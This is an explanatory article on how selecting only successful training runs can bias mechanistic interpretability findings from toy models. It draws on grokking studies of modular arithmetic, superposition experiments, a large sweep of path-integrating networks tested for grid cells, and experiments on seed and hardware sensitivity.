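# Survivorship bias in interpreting toy models that trained successfully

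## What is a toy model, and what can happen when it is trained?

In artificial intelligence research, a toy model is a small neural network that researchers train on a simple artificial task so that they can study closely how it works. A neural network is a program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values, then many thousands of times compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people therefore decide how a network learns but not what it learns.

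In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a network's insides to find out what it learned. They often call this reverse-engineering, because they start with a finished product and work back to its design. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides the job into decomposition, description and validation. The researcher splits the network into parts small enough to analyse, proposes what each part computes, and then tests the proposal, for instance by removing a part and checking that the output changes as predicted. If this goes well, the researcher ends up with an account of the network's mechanism, the procedure by which it turns input into output.

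Interpreting a large language model is very hard, partly because nobody can list all the possible inputs or say what the correct procedure would look like. A toy model trained on a well-understood task removes both obstacles. Researchers therefore use toy models as controlled settings for developing and checking their tools, a practice described in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). Toy models also train quickly. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) reports a 400,000-step training run that took 611 seconds on a laptop's graphics chip. At that speed a researcher could train a hundred networks in less than a day, so training time is seldom a good reason for looking at only one or two.

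### Modular addition

Modular addition, written a + b mod p, is so common a task in this work that *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes it as a standard testbed. The answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 10, for example, 7 + 8 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 5. Hours on a clock add the same way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

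Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so there are p × p possible pairs and a single table holds them all. Here is the table for p = 5, with ten of its 25 answers hidden:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

The visible cells are the training pairs, and the network adjusts its weights to get them right. The hidden cells are the held-out pairs, which are used only for testing. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) liken filling in the hidden cells to solving a Sudoku. Their networks receive each number as an abstract symbol without digits, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. A network can learn such facts only from how the symbols combine.

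Accuracy on the training pairs is poor evidence that it has done so, since a network with enough weights can store the answers one by one. Accuracy on held-out pairs separates a stored list from something more general. Published studies use bigger tables than the one above. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs, and Manir and Rupa trained on 1,882 of them and held out the other 7,527.

Because the table is small, a researcher who thinks a network uses a certain procedure can also check this on every possible input. The best-known analysis of this kind, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), describes a network that adds by rotating around a circle. Other researchers, whose work *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reviews, have since found a qualitatively different algorithm in networks trained on the same task.

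### Seeds, hyperparameters and weight decay

A run is one complete training of a network from one starting point with one set of hyperparameters, the settings that the researcher chooses beforehand. These include the network's width and depth, the number of training steps, and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed can produce quite a different result. In one group of five runs by Manir and Rupa, four networks generalized to the held-out pairs, but the fifth had not done so after 400,000 steps. Studies also differ in what the seed covers. Power and colleagues drew a new random set of training pairs for each run, whereas Manir and Rupa used the same split throughout. "Three seeds" may therefore mean three sets of training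 pairs in one paper and three sets of starting weights on the same pairs in another.

Weight decay is a hyperparameter that steadily shrinks the network's weights. In its most common form, each step removes a fraction of every weight equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. Power and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 and a strength of 1, so every weight lost a thousandth of its size per step and stayed large only if training on the examples kept increasing it. The usual explanation of why this helps, which Manir and Rupa take from earlier work, is that a network can fit its training pairs either by memorizing or by generalizing, and the generalizing solution has smaller weights, so constant shrinking favours it. But too much shrinking can stop a network from fitting even its training pairs.

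### The discovery of grokking

Power and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables like these for about a dozen operations. Their most striking example was division modulo 97, with half of the table as training pairs. The network fitted those pairs almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs barely improved for the first 100,000 steps, then climbed until it was nearly perfect at close to a million steps.

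They named this grokking, meaning generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training examples. It contradicted the usual expectation that a network will improve little once it has fitted its training data and its held-out error has stopped falling.

For that example, the team turned weight decay off and allowed ten times their usual number of steps to show how late generalization can begin. Long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other adjustments, and the learning rate had to fall within a range of about a factor of ten. Networks trained on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, memorized their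 training data but never generalized within the step budget, even with 95% of the table to train on.

Power and colleagues had also tuned their hyperparameters beforehand, partly on modular addition itself, and chose a simple configuration that performed well. This is ordinary good practice, but it means that some selection for success happened before the first published run. Later researchers have reused the setup.

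### Four outcomes

Grokking is one of several possible outcomes of training. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained networks across a grid of hyperparameters and sorted the results into four outcomes, using a threshold of 90% accuracy and a limit of 100,000 steps. They plotted the outcomes as regions of a phase diagram, named by analogy with the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

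| Outcome | Over 90% on training pairs within 100,000 steps? | Over 90% on held-out pairs within 100,000 steps? | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Confusion | No | No | Does not apply |

By this standard, runs that show comprehension or grokking succeed, and runs that show memorization or confusion fail. Of the failed runs, only the memorizing ones fit their training pairs.

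Their simplest model was trained on ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, without the remainder step. The model assigns each number a list of adjustable values, called its embedding. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is a training pair and 5 + 9 is held out. If training has made the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input in both cases and returns 14 for both, so the network gets 5 + 9 right without having trained on it. If the embeddings have no such order, a flexible decoder can still fit the training pairs, but it has no basis for getting the held-out pairs right.

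The outcome depends largely on which part learns faster. Liu and colleagues found that a fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorization, because the decoder fitted the answers before the embeddings became organized. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. With an extremely slow decoder, the network still generalized, but only after a long time. When they fixed the embeddings' learning rate and varied the decoder's weight decay, a fast decoder with little decay memorized, while one with heavy decay ended in confusion because it was too constrained to fit anything. Grokking occurred in a band of settings between comprehension and memorization. They took this as a sign that grokking comes from badly tuned hyperparameters, although the field has learned a lot from grokked networks.

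Other settings also shifted the boundaries between these outcomes. Smaller starting values for the embeddings made comprehension more likely, as did combining large batches (the number of examples behind each update) with a slow-learning decoder. With small batches, a slow-learning decoder tended to lead to grokking instead. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, moderate weight decay sped up generalization considerably. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and eliminated grokking.

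The map differs between kinds of network. In the addition model, memorization went with a high decoder learning rate. When the same team induced grokking in a network that classifies handwritten digits, memorization went with a low learning rate in the last layer, which they treated as the decoder. In both networks, memorization also went with low weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, extended grokking beyond arithmetic by inducing it on images, language and molecules, and they also removed it from algorithmic tasks.

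The choice of training pairs can decide the outcome even when every hyperparameter stays the same. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half the table for addition modulo 97, a setup in which the model normally groks. They then changed only the split, putting each pair on the same side as its mirror image, so that if 3 + 8 was held out, 8 + 3 was too. Over ten seeds, with a different split each time, held-out accuracy stayed low. A random split puts only about half of the mirror pairs on the same side, so researchers who split at random would rarely come across this failure.

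The borders between these outcomes are partly a matter of convention. For the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for held-out accuracy to 60%. Manir and Rupa require 99% and allow at least 400,000 steps. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking when held-out accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 passes through the training data after training accuracy has reached 100%. These differences can change a run's label. The division example that made grokking famous had barely begun to generalize at 100,000 steps, so it would count as memorization under the criteria in the table above. Some runs that a study counts as failures may have been stopped too soon.

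### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that came through some selection, when the members that dropped out differ in ways that matter. The standard illustration is the wartime work of the statistician Abraham Wald, who had to estimate how vulnerable the parts of a military aircraft were from damage to the planes that came back. In an invented example in Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of the wartime memoranda, the engines make up 27% of a plane's surface but show only 19% of the hits on returning planes, and the calculation makes them the most dangerous place to be hit, because planes struck there tended not to return. (The popular version, in which Wald sets the generals straight about where to put the armour, goes well beyond the surviving documents, as Casselman shows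 in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.)

A researcher who examines only the networks that generalized is like someone who examines only the planes that came back. If a feature appears in every one of these networks, it may be what made them succeed, or it may be just as common in the networks that memorized. Researchers cannot tell which from the successful runs alone. Wald could not inspect the missing planes and had to reason about them from assumptions, but a failed network is usually still available or can be retrained in ten minutes. What do researchers miss when they examine only one or two of the four outcomes?

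## How are runs left out, and how can that distort a finding?

A run can drop out of a study at five stages. Researchers search for settings that work and abandon the rest. They stop training after a fixed number of steps. They apply a success filter, which keeps only the runs that reach an accuracy threshold on held-out examples. Some also apply a legibility filter, which keeps only the runs whose internal structure fits the analysis they can carry out. Then they choose what to publish. Each choice can be sensible, but together they may leave a small and unusual group of networks, and a mechanism found in all of them may still be rare overall.

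### Where runs drop out

The search for settings is easy to overlook because it happens before the runs that a paper describes. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) reports its search in detail. The researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 to compare AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights), with Muon, a newer one. They tried eleven combinations of learning rate and weight decay for AdamW and nine for Muon, with one seed for each. They counted a run as grokked once its held-out accuracy was at least 95% on five consecutive checks, 100 steps apart.

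The fastest AdamW setting grokked after 6,300 steps but then repeatedly lost accuracy, so the team chose the fastest setting that had never fallen back below 95%. They then ran both settings with five seeds. Three of the five runs at the fastest setting never grokked. At the chosen setting, four of the five runs dipped below 95% at least once, and the deepest dip reached 27.59%. The chosen setting had looked stable because the team had first tried it with only one seed. This risk is common when each setting is run only once, because the best result is usually partly due to luck and may not repeat with another seed.

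A fixed training budget excludes slow runs. A limit of 100,000 steps, for example, would have excluded the division example that made grokking famous. Janati and colleagues had the same problem with a four-block network trained with AdamW, which reached 96.69% but had not sustained 95% when training stopped at 300,000 steps. Statisticians call such a result censored, meaning that the researcher knows only that the true time exceeds the limit. If one mechanism takes longer to form than another, a short budget will make the slower one look rarer than it is.

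Counting only successful runs can also distort a simple average. All nine Muon settings grokked, after 13,011 steps on average. Seven of the eleven AdamW settings grokked, after 30,486 steps on average, which makes Muon look about 2.3 times as fast. Janati and colleagues point out that the AdamW average excludes the four settings that had not grokked by the limit of 100,000 steps. Leaving them out makes AdamW look faster than it was. Counting each of them as 100,000 steps raises the AdamW average to about 55,800 and the ratio to 4.3, and even these figures are too low because all four would have needed more than 100,000 steps.

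Whether a run passes can also depend on when someone tests the network. All nine Muon settings lost held-out accuracy at some point after grokking. In one run, sampled every ten steps, accuracy fell from 100% to 19.04% between consecutive samples and was back at 99.90% within 300 steps. This run would have counted as a failure if judged at its low point, but anyone who saved only the final network would have counted it as a success and missed the collapse.

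A network that trained successfully may still be impossible to interpret. Researchers often pick tasks and networks on which their tools work well. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper calls the result "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Casper therefore gave solvers two trained networks, rather than letting them choose their own, and asked them to work out the rule behind each network's training labels.

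Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn tried to explain both networks. The first sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes by their distance from one particular image. Those very close to it or very far from it belonged to the first class, and those in between belonged to the second. They found that the network had developed detectors for that image and "anti-detectors" for images unlike it, and that it put any image that activated either kind into the first class. Their explanation was clean, even though nobody had chosen the network for being explainable.

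The second network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of numbers by an irregular rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could show which parts of the network performed the classification, but they argued that recovering the rule itself was not feasible. The network seemed to classify each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs, not by a compact procedure.

Two networks are too few to estimate a rate, and Casper meant the second puzzle partly to show how hard recovery can be. But a study with a legibility filter would have kept the first network and dropped the second, and its readers might have concluded that such networks generally learn neat algorithms. Some studies of modular addition also use such filters, including the one that named two of the mechanisms the Clock and the Pizza.

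The effect of publication is harder to measure from outside. A researcher who finds a tangled mechanism, rather than an elegant algorithm that would make a paper, may move on to another task without reporting it. Researchers also choose which networks to show in a published paper's figures. Janati and colleagues released 191 run logs with their code, so readers can look up runs that the paper covers only briefly. Without such records, readers depend on the authors to describe how they chose.

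### How *Toy Models of Superposition* chose its networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used three different methods to choose which runs to report in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they described them in the paper. They studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature here is a single input number that is usually zero. The network compresses the features into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the original list. Its loss is the reconstruction error, with important features counting for more.

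The smallest version has two features but only one dimension. The network can store either feature and ignore the other. It can also store both, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number, which works as long as the two are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues mapped which arrangement appears at each combination of importance and sparsity (how often the features are zero). For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine to reduce noise.

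If nine of ten networks stored both features and one got stuck with a single feature, discarding the worst tenth could hide that outcome, and the map would show perfect agreement. But the sharp boundaries on the map from the trained networks probably don't come from this choice. The team also calculated the loss of each arrangement mathematically, and the map of the best arrangements had the same kind of boundaries.

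They selected runs more strictly when they put five features into two dimensions. When all five are equally common, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Once one feature becomes about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement drops it and stores the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in whichever arrangement was worse, so they fitted each network several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss. But they also plotted the inferior fits. The pentagons fell along one curve of loss and the opposite pairs along another, and the two curves crossed where the best arrangement changed. The winning fits alone would have shown that a switch happened, but not how high each arrangement's loss was where the other arrangement was better.

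The strictest selection was for networks with ten features and five neurons. For each network in the figure, the team trained 1,000 and showed the one with the lowest loss. They write that typical solutions were "often similar" to the ones shown, and that choosing the best revealed more structure in how features line up with neurons. They don't say how many were similar.

Training 1,000 networks and keeping the best is a good way to find the best arrangement. Training is then a search method, and the other 999 networks are failed attempts. A reader who wants to know what training usually produces needs those 999 as well. The difference matters when researchers apply lessons from toy models to large ones, because a company that trains a very expensive network does not train 1,000 of them and keep the best. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what will generalize to real networks.

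### Four kinds of claim

Whether the missing runs matter therefore depends on the claim. Here are four that researchers might make about the rotation mechanism for modular addition.

| Kind of claim | Example | Runs needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is possible | A network can learn to add by rotation | One network |
| Successful networks use it | Networks that generalize add by rotation | A fair sample of successful runs |
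| Training in this way produces it | Networks trained with these settings learn rotation | A fair sample of all runs, including failures |
| It explains success | Networks generalize because they learn rotation | Successful runs, with failed runs as a control group |

Which runs a researcher can leave out depends on the claim. Failed runs don't matter if the claim is only that a mechanism is possible. They can also be left out of a claim about what successful networks use, but leaving out successful networks that are hard to interpret can distort that finding. A claim about what training produces must be based on every run, including failures. Explaining why some networks succeed requires comparing them with those that failed.

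Janati and colleagues needed only five collapses, one for each of five seeds, to identify which part of the network was damaged. In their setup, Muon updates the matrices in the middle of the network, while AdamW updates the embeddings at the start and the readout, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. The team saved the network immediately before and after the single update that did the damage, then combined parts of the two versions. With the new features, the old readout still scored between 91% and 100% on held-out pairs, while the new readout scored between about 1% and 66%, so the update had damaged the readout.

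The collapsed networks' features still held the information. New readouts that the team fitted to these networks, using only training pairs, scored between 98.20% and 100% on held-out pairs. The team also suspected that rounding errors in calculating the training loss when it is nearly zero were causing the collapses. They switched to a more accurate calculation from step 6,000 onwards, and none of the five runs collapsed again by step 100,000.

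This is strong evidence that a network can collapse through its readout and still retain what it learned, but it doesn't show how common such collapses are. The team describes the runs as "five selected trajectories". All five come from one setting, which the team chose for its speed from a search in which every Muon setting was unstable.

A further experiment shows why generalizing from them would be unwise. The team added a step that rescales the network's internal values, used the accurate calculation from the start, and ran four new seeds planned in advance. All four collapsed, between steps 14,271 and 15,789, but this time the damage came from the embeddings, and fresh readouts recovered between 2.65% and 93.82%. In the earlier design, the readout had caused all five collapses.

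### What the unopened runs could change

When researchers know how many runs they left out, they can work out how wrong they might be. Let M stand for having a certain mechanism, S for success and F for failure. P(M) is the prevalence of the mechanism among all runs, P(M|S) is its prevalence among successful runs, and P(S) is the share of runs that succeed. Then

P(M) = P(M|S)P(S) + P(M|F)P(F)

The prevalence among all runs is thus an average of the prevalence among successes, P(M|S), and the prevalence among failures, P(M|F), weighted by the size of each group. A study that examines only successful networks measures P(M|S) but not P(M|F).

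In an invented example, a team trains 200 networks, of which 120 succeed and 80 fail. The team examines the 120 successful networks and finds M in 108 of them, or 90%. That figure applies only to successful runs. Among all 200 runs, the prevalence of M could be anywhere from 54% (108 networks), if none of the failed networks has it, to 94% (188 networks), if all of them do.

The two bounds are 40 percentage points apart, which equals the share of runs that nobody examined. The failure rate therefore limits how much a success filter can distort the prevalence. If 95% of runs succeed, ignoring the failures can move the prevalence by at most five points. If only 20% succeed, the successful runs are weak evidence of what training usually produces.

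Now suppose the team goes back and opens the 80 failed networks. Two possible results lead to very different conclusions:

| | M in 72 of the 80 failures | M in 8 of the 80 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence among successful runs | 90% | 90% |
| Prevalence among failed runs | 90% | 10% |
| Prevalence among all runs | 90% | 58% |
| Share of runs with M that succeed | 108 of 180 (60%) | 108 of 116 (93%) |
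| Share of runs without M that succeed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

In the middle column, a network with M is no more likely to succeed than one without it, even though nine out of ten successful networks have M. In the right-hand column, M is strongly associated with success. The successful runs look the same in both columns, so studying them further could not show which column is correct.

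Even a strong association between M and good accuracy would not show that one causes the other, because a third factor, such as a favourable level of weight decay, might produce both. Researchers can test whether a network relies on M by removing it and seeing whether accuracy falls. To find out whether M makes training succeed, they would have to encourage or block it during training and compare the results.

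A legibility filter widens the bounds in the same way. Suppose the team can interpret only 40 of the 120 successful networks, and 36 of those 40, again 90%, have M. The other 80 successful networks could all lack M or all have it, so the prevalence among successes could be anywhere from 30% (36 of 120) to about 97% (116 of 120). If the team hasn't examined the 80 failures either, the prevalence across all 200 runs could be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

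The unread networks may well differ from the readable ones. Researchers often build a tool after finding a mechanism, and the tool then works best on networks that have that mechanism. In that case, the 90% among readable networks is likely to be too high for the unread ones. The main advantage of the bounds is that they do not depend on any guess about this difference. They do depend on the number of excluded runs, so readers cannot calculate them if a paper does not report that number.

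### Do networks that track position develop grid cells?

In neuroscience, a large sweep tested a result that earlier researchers had obtained from selected settings. Rats and other mammals have brain cells that help them keep track of where they are. A place cell fires when the animal is at one or a few particular spots. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists suspect that grid cells help with path integration, in which an animal works out its position by adding up its own movements.

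Several teams trained recurrent neural networks (RNNs) on this task. These networks carry information forward from one moment to the next, so they can keep a running estimate of their position. The teams reported that units in the networks fired in grid patterns. If every network that learns to track position develops grids, this might explain why brains have them. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) summarize their version of the result in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells." Nonnegative firing means that a unit's activity cannot drop below zero.

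In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how likely grid cells are to appear in a network trained on path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks to compute position from a starting point and a stream of velocities, taken from a simulated walk around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the type of network, the optimizer, the seed and many other settings, including the format of the position output. A network counted as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres. To look for grid cells, they scored every unit on how closely its firing map resembled a hexagonal lattice.

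The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those showed activity that could be classed as grid cells. In the notation above, P(S) is about 90% and P(M|S) about 10%, so between about 9% and 19% of all the networks had possible grid cells, depending on how many of the failed networks had them.

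Even the 10% figure is generous. A whole network counted if it had one high-scoring unit, and some high-scoring units had no repeating pattern. The team also could not try every combination of settings, so they concentrated on the region where earlier papers had found grids. The 10% therefore describes that region, and a broader search would probably have found a smaller share.

The form of the network's required output mattered most. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grid cells in networks that had to report position as ordinary coordinates or as a distance and an angle. Other networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is near the cell's centre. They found no grid cells in these networks either when the place cells had simple bump-shaped activity. Grid cells appeared when each place cell also had an inhibitory ring, which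 suppressed its activity in the zone around its centre.

The ring matters because it gives the training targets a characteristic spacing. Any pattern of activity across the arena can be broken down into waves of different lengths. With simple bumps, the strongest component is flat. With the right kind of ring, the strongest components are waves of one particular length, and such waves running in three directions add up to a hexagonal lattice. Training a network to reproduce these targets therefore pushes it to develop units with that spacing. When the researchers widened the targets, the spacing of the grids grew, so it reflected their choice of target and could not serve as a prediction about the brain.

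Some decisive choices were hard to see in the earlier papers. Several of them describe the ring-shaped target as the difference between two bell curves of equal height, but their code used a related formula called a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, they got no grids. They then searched bell-curve targets more finely in the range where theory allowed grids. Of 1,086 runs, only one had a higher grid score than the reference networks, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds did not. A paper that reported only the successful run would have made the result look more reliable than it was.

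They also made the simulated place cells more like real ones, which vary in size and often respond to several places. The networks tracked position as well as before, but the grid cells disappeared.

Sorscher and colleagues, whose models were criticized, set out in their paper which constraints lead to which pattern, and they do not claim that path integration alone is enough. They tested three kinds of network. Broad place-cell targets without a ring gave square grids, and adding the ring gave irregular patterns. When they also banned negative activity, all three networks gave hexagonal grids. One of the three does no path integration, and their theory explains its grids by the fact that all three produce place-cell activity through a single layer of connections. They regard the constraints as simple and biologically plausible.

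Sorscher and several co-authors also replied directly to the sweep. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Sorscher's group took the sweep as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and maintained that the existing theory already covered its results. The group also disputed two findings. They argued that bump-shaped targets should produce grids with suitable settings, and released new code to show this. They also argued that the ring-shaped targets were robust to changes in width.

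Schaeffer and colleagues replied that researchers had picked targets that lead to grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of learning to navigate. Their complaint had always been about this, not about tuning itself. They think the theory is really about the structure of the targets, since it predicts grids even in networks that receive no information about movement.

The critics also examined the new code for bump-shaped targets. It used a more elaborate network with 50% dropout, and it produced square lattices. The lattices vanished when the critics reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, although the networks could still track position. The reply had tested ring-shaped targets 11 to 13 centimetres wide, whereas the original sweep had covered 8 to 20. The reply had also used larger networks, so the critics repeated their sweep with 4,096 units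 instead of 1,024 and again found that grids appeared at some widths and not others.

This is the critics' account, but some points are not in dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the main result of the earlier work when they used its targets, so networks clearly can develop grid-like units in this way. Both sides also agree that the form of the target matters a great deal. They still disagree about whether the ring is a reasonable assumption about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells show no such inhibitory zone.

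The sweep contradicts the broad claim that learning to track position generally produces grid cells. About nine in ten of the networks that tracked position well had no unit that even resembled a grid cell, so grid cells cannot be necessary for the task. Leaving out failed runs explains little of the original impression, because almost every network learned the task. The selection happened earlier, when researchers settled on a training target that produced the pattern they already knew from the brain.

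Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that trained networks are most useful when they produce a prediction that researchers can test in the brain. He finds "postdiction" less persuasive, because a network has so many adjustable parts that getting it to reproduce a known result is not very surprising.

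## How often do toy models fail to generalize, and what decides it?

Most networks in the grid-cell sweep learned their task, but toy models of modular arithmetic are less dependable. Depending on the setting, every run generalizes, none does, or a new seed or even a different computer can change the outcome. A researcher cannot tell from a single run which kind of setting it came from. That requires the grok-rate, which is the share of runs in a setting that reach the accuracy threshold on held-out examples.

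In July 2026, one researcher published grok-rates for Glimmer-1-Base, a publicly released transformer with 11,856 weights. The tasks were sums and products of digits, with a modulus of at most 10. A run counted as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%, a lenient threshold compared with the 95% or 99% that other studies require. Much of the work used addition modulo 10, which has 100 possible input pairs. Training on 80 of them leaves 20 for testing, so each test pair accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, and 14 correct answers are enough to pass.

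### How much of the table the network sees

The share of possible inputs in the training set strongly affected whether the network generalized. One of the harder tasks, (a × b + c × d) mod 10, has 10,000 possible inputs. None of ten runs grokked when trained on about 8% of them, but the same network learned the task almost perfectly when trained on 40%. Anyone who had tried only the smaller training set might have concluded that the task was too hard for such a small network.

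The researcher also split this task between two networks, one for multiplying and one for adding. A single network trained on 160 examples of the whole task, or 1.6% of the possible inputs, never grokked in ten runs. The two networks also used 160 examples in total, but 80 multiplications and 80 additions cover 80% of each operation's small table. The pair passed in four of ten runs at a weight decay of 0.01 and in all ten at 0.1. A single network that also learned to write out the intermediate results never passed, so the extra guidance doesn't explain the difference.

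But a pair could pass without both parts having generalized. In one of the successful pairs, the adding network scored 97% on sums it had seen in training and 10% on the rest. The pair did well because most of the sums it needed were among the 80 that the adding network had memorized.

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, found a similar jump on addition modulo 113. They trained 16 networks on each of three shares of the possible pairs, for up to 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). None grokked with 25% of the pairs, 11 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. However, all 16 networks at each share used the same random split, so the particular pairs in the training set may explain some of the difference. This is a serious possibility, since Tian and colleagues prevented generalization by changing only the split. Opus and Lu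 therefore treat the three counts as results for three particular training sets.

Their study also shows how a success filter can enter through a sensible rule. They wanted to compare the networks' weights before and after grokking, and decided in advance to analyse only groups in which at least 12 of the 16 runs had grokked. The 30% group missed by one. The comparison therefore covered only the group in which every network had succeeded. (A coding error, which they report, made the comparison invalid anyway.)

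### Weight decay

On addition modulo 10, with 80% of the pairs in the training set, the Glimmer experiments gave these results:

| Weight decay | Grok-rate | Average best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Moderate decay helped a great deal, but strong decay severely impaired learning. At a decay of 1.0, average accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing a digit, so these networks had probably not learned even their training pairs. Liu and colleagues call this outcome confusion.

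The write-up reports ten seeds for each row, but ten seeds cannot produce 27%. That figure matches a separate experiment at the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked, so the researcher probably used the larger sample for that row. The 90% comes from nine of ten runs, though another experiment at the same decay supports it, with 86 successes in 100 runs. The difference between 20% and 27% is too small to be meaningful when one of the figures comes from ten runs.

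The failure rate limits how much selecting only successful runs can distort a mechanism's estimated prevalence. For this network, lowering the decay from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the maximum possible error from about 14 percentage points to about 73.

A decay strength that suits one network may be useless for another. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained larger networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Nearly all of them grokked at a decay of 1.0 or more, although Glimmer never grokked at 1.0. Fewer than 60% grokked at 0.1, where Glimmer did best.

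*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weight decay itself causes generalization. A one-layer transformer was first trained until it had memorized its training pairs. Weight decay was then switched off in three runs, and in three others the weights were rescaled after every step so that their overall size could not shrink. None of the six grokked within 30,000 steps, while three untouched runs did so after roughly 2,000 to 4,000. Cutting all the weights by 10% at once made no clear difference to the timing, although with three runs only a large effect would have shown. Gradual shrinking therefore seems to matter in this setup. The six runs might still have grokked with more training, since the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay after close to a million steps.

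### The same seed on a different computer

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but the last ones still depend on the order. When a processor splits a long sum among parallel threads, the order changes.

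The Glimmer researcher tested whether such tiny differences matter. The task was addition modulo 10 with a weight decay of 0.01. For each of 300 seeds, the researcher trained the network with one thread, with four and with sixteen. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights, training pairs and batch order. Four and sixteen threads gave identical results on every seed, so the useful comparison is between one thread and four:

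| | Grokked with four threads | Did not grok with four threads |
|---|---|---|
| **Grokked with one thread** | 53 | 21 |
| **Did not grok with one thread** | 28 | 198 |

The number of successes hardly changed, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. But 49 of the 300 seeds, or 16%, changed outcome. Some had been close to the threshold, where one more wrong answer is enough to change the outcome. Others changed far more, with one seed falling from 80% accuracy to zero and another rising from 25% to 100%.

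To check whether one thread count was better overall, the researcher used McNemar's test, which uses only the seeds whose outcome changed. If neither setting had an advantage, each of these 49 seeds would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would occur 39% of the time. The split is therefore no sign of an advantage. The data also make an overall shift of more than about seven percentage points unlikely.

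A second test trained the network on both a CPU and a GPU, using the same 100 seeds and a weight decay of 0.1. The network grokked 86 times on the CPU and 85 times on the GPU, but 19 seeds grokked on only one of the two. The number of such seeds depends heavily on the threshold for grokking, ranging from 8 to 23 for thresholds between 60% and 80%.

If the outcomes on the CPU and the GPU had been unrelated, about 25 of the 100 seeds would have differed by chance. The actual number, 19, was not much lower, so a seed's result on the CPU was a poor guide to its result on the GPU. In the thread experiment, about 115 of the 300 seeds would have differed if the outcomes had been unrelated, but only 49 did. The seed strongly influenced the outcome there but did not fully determine it.

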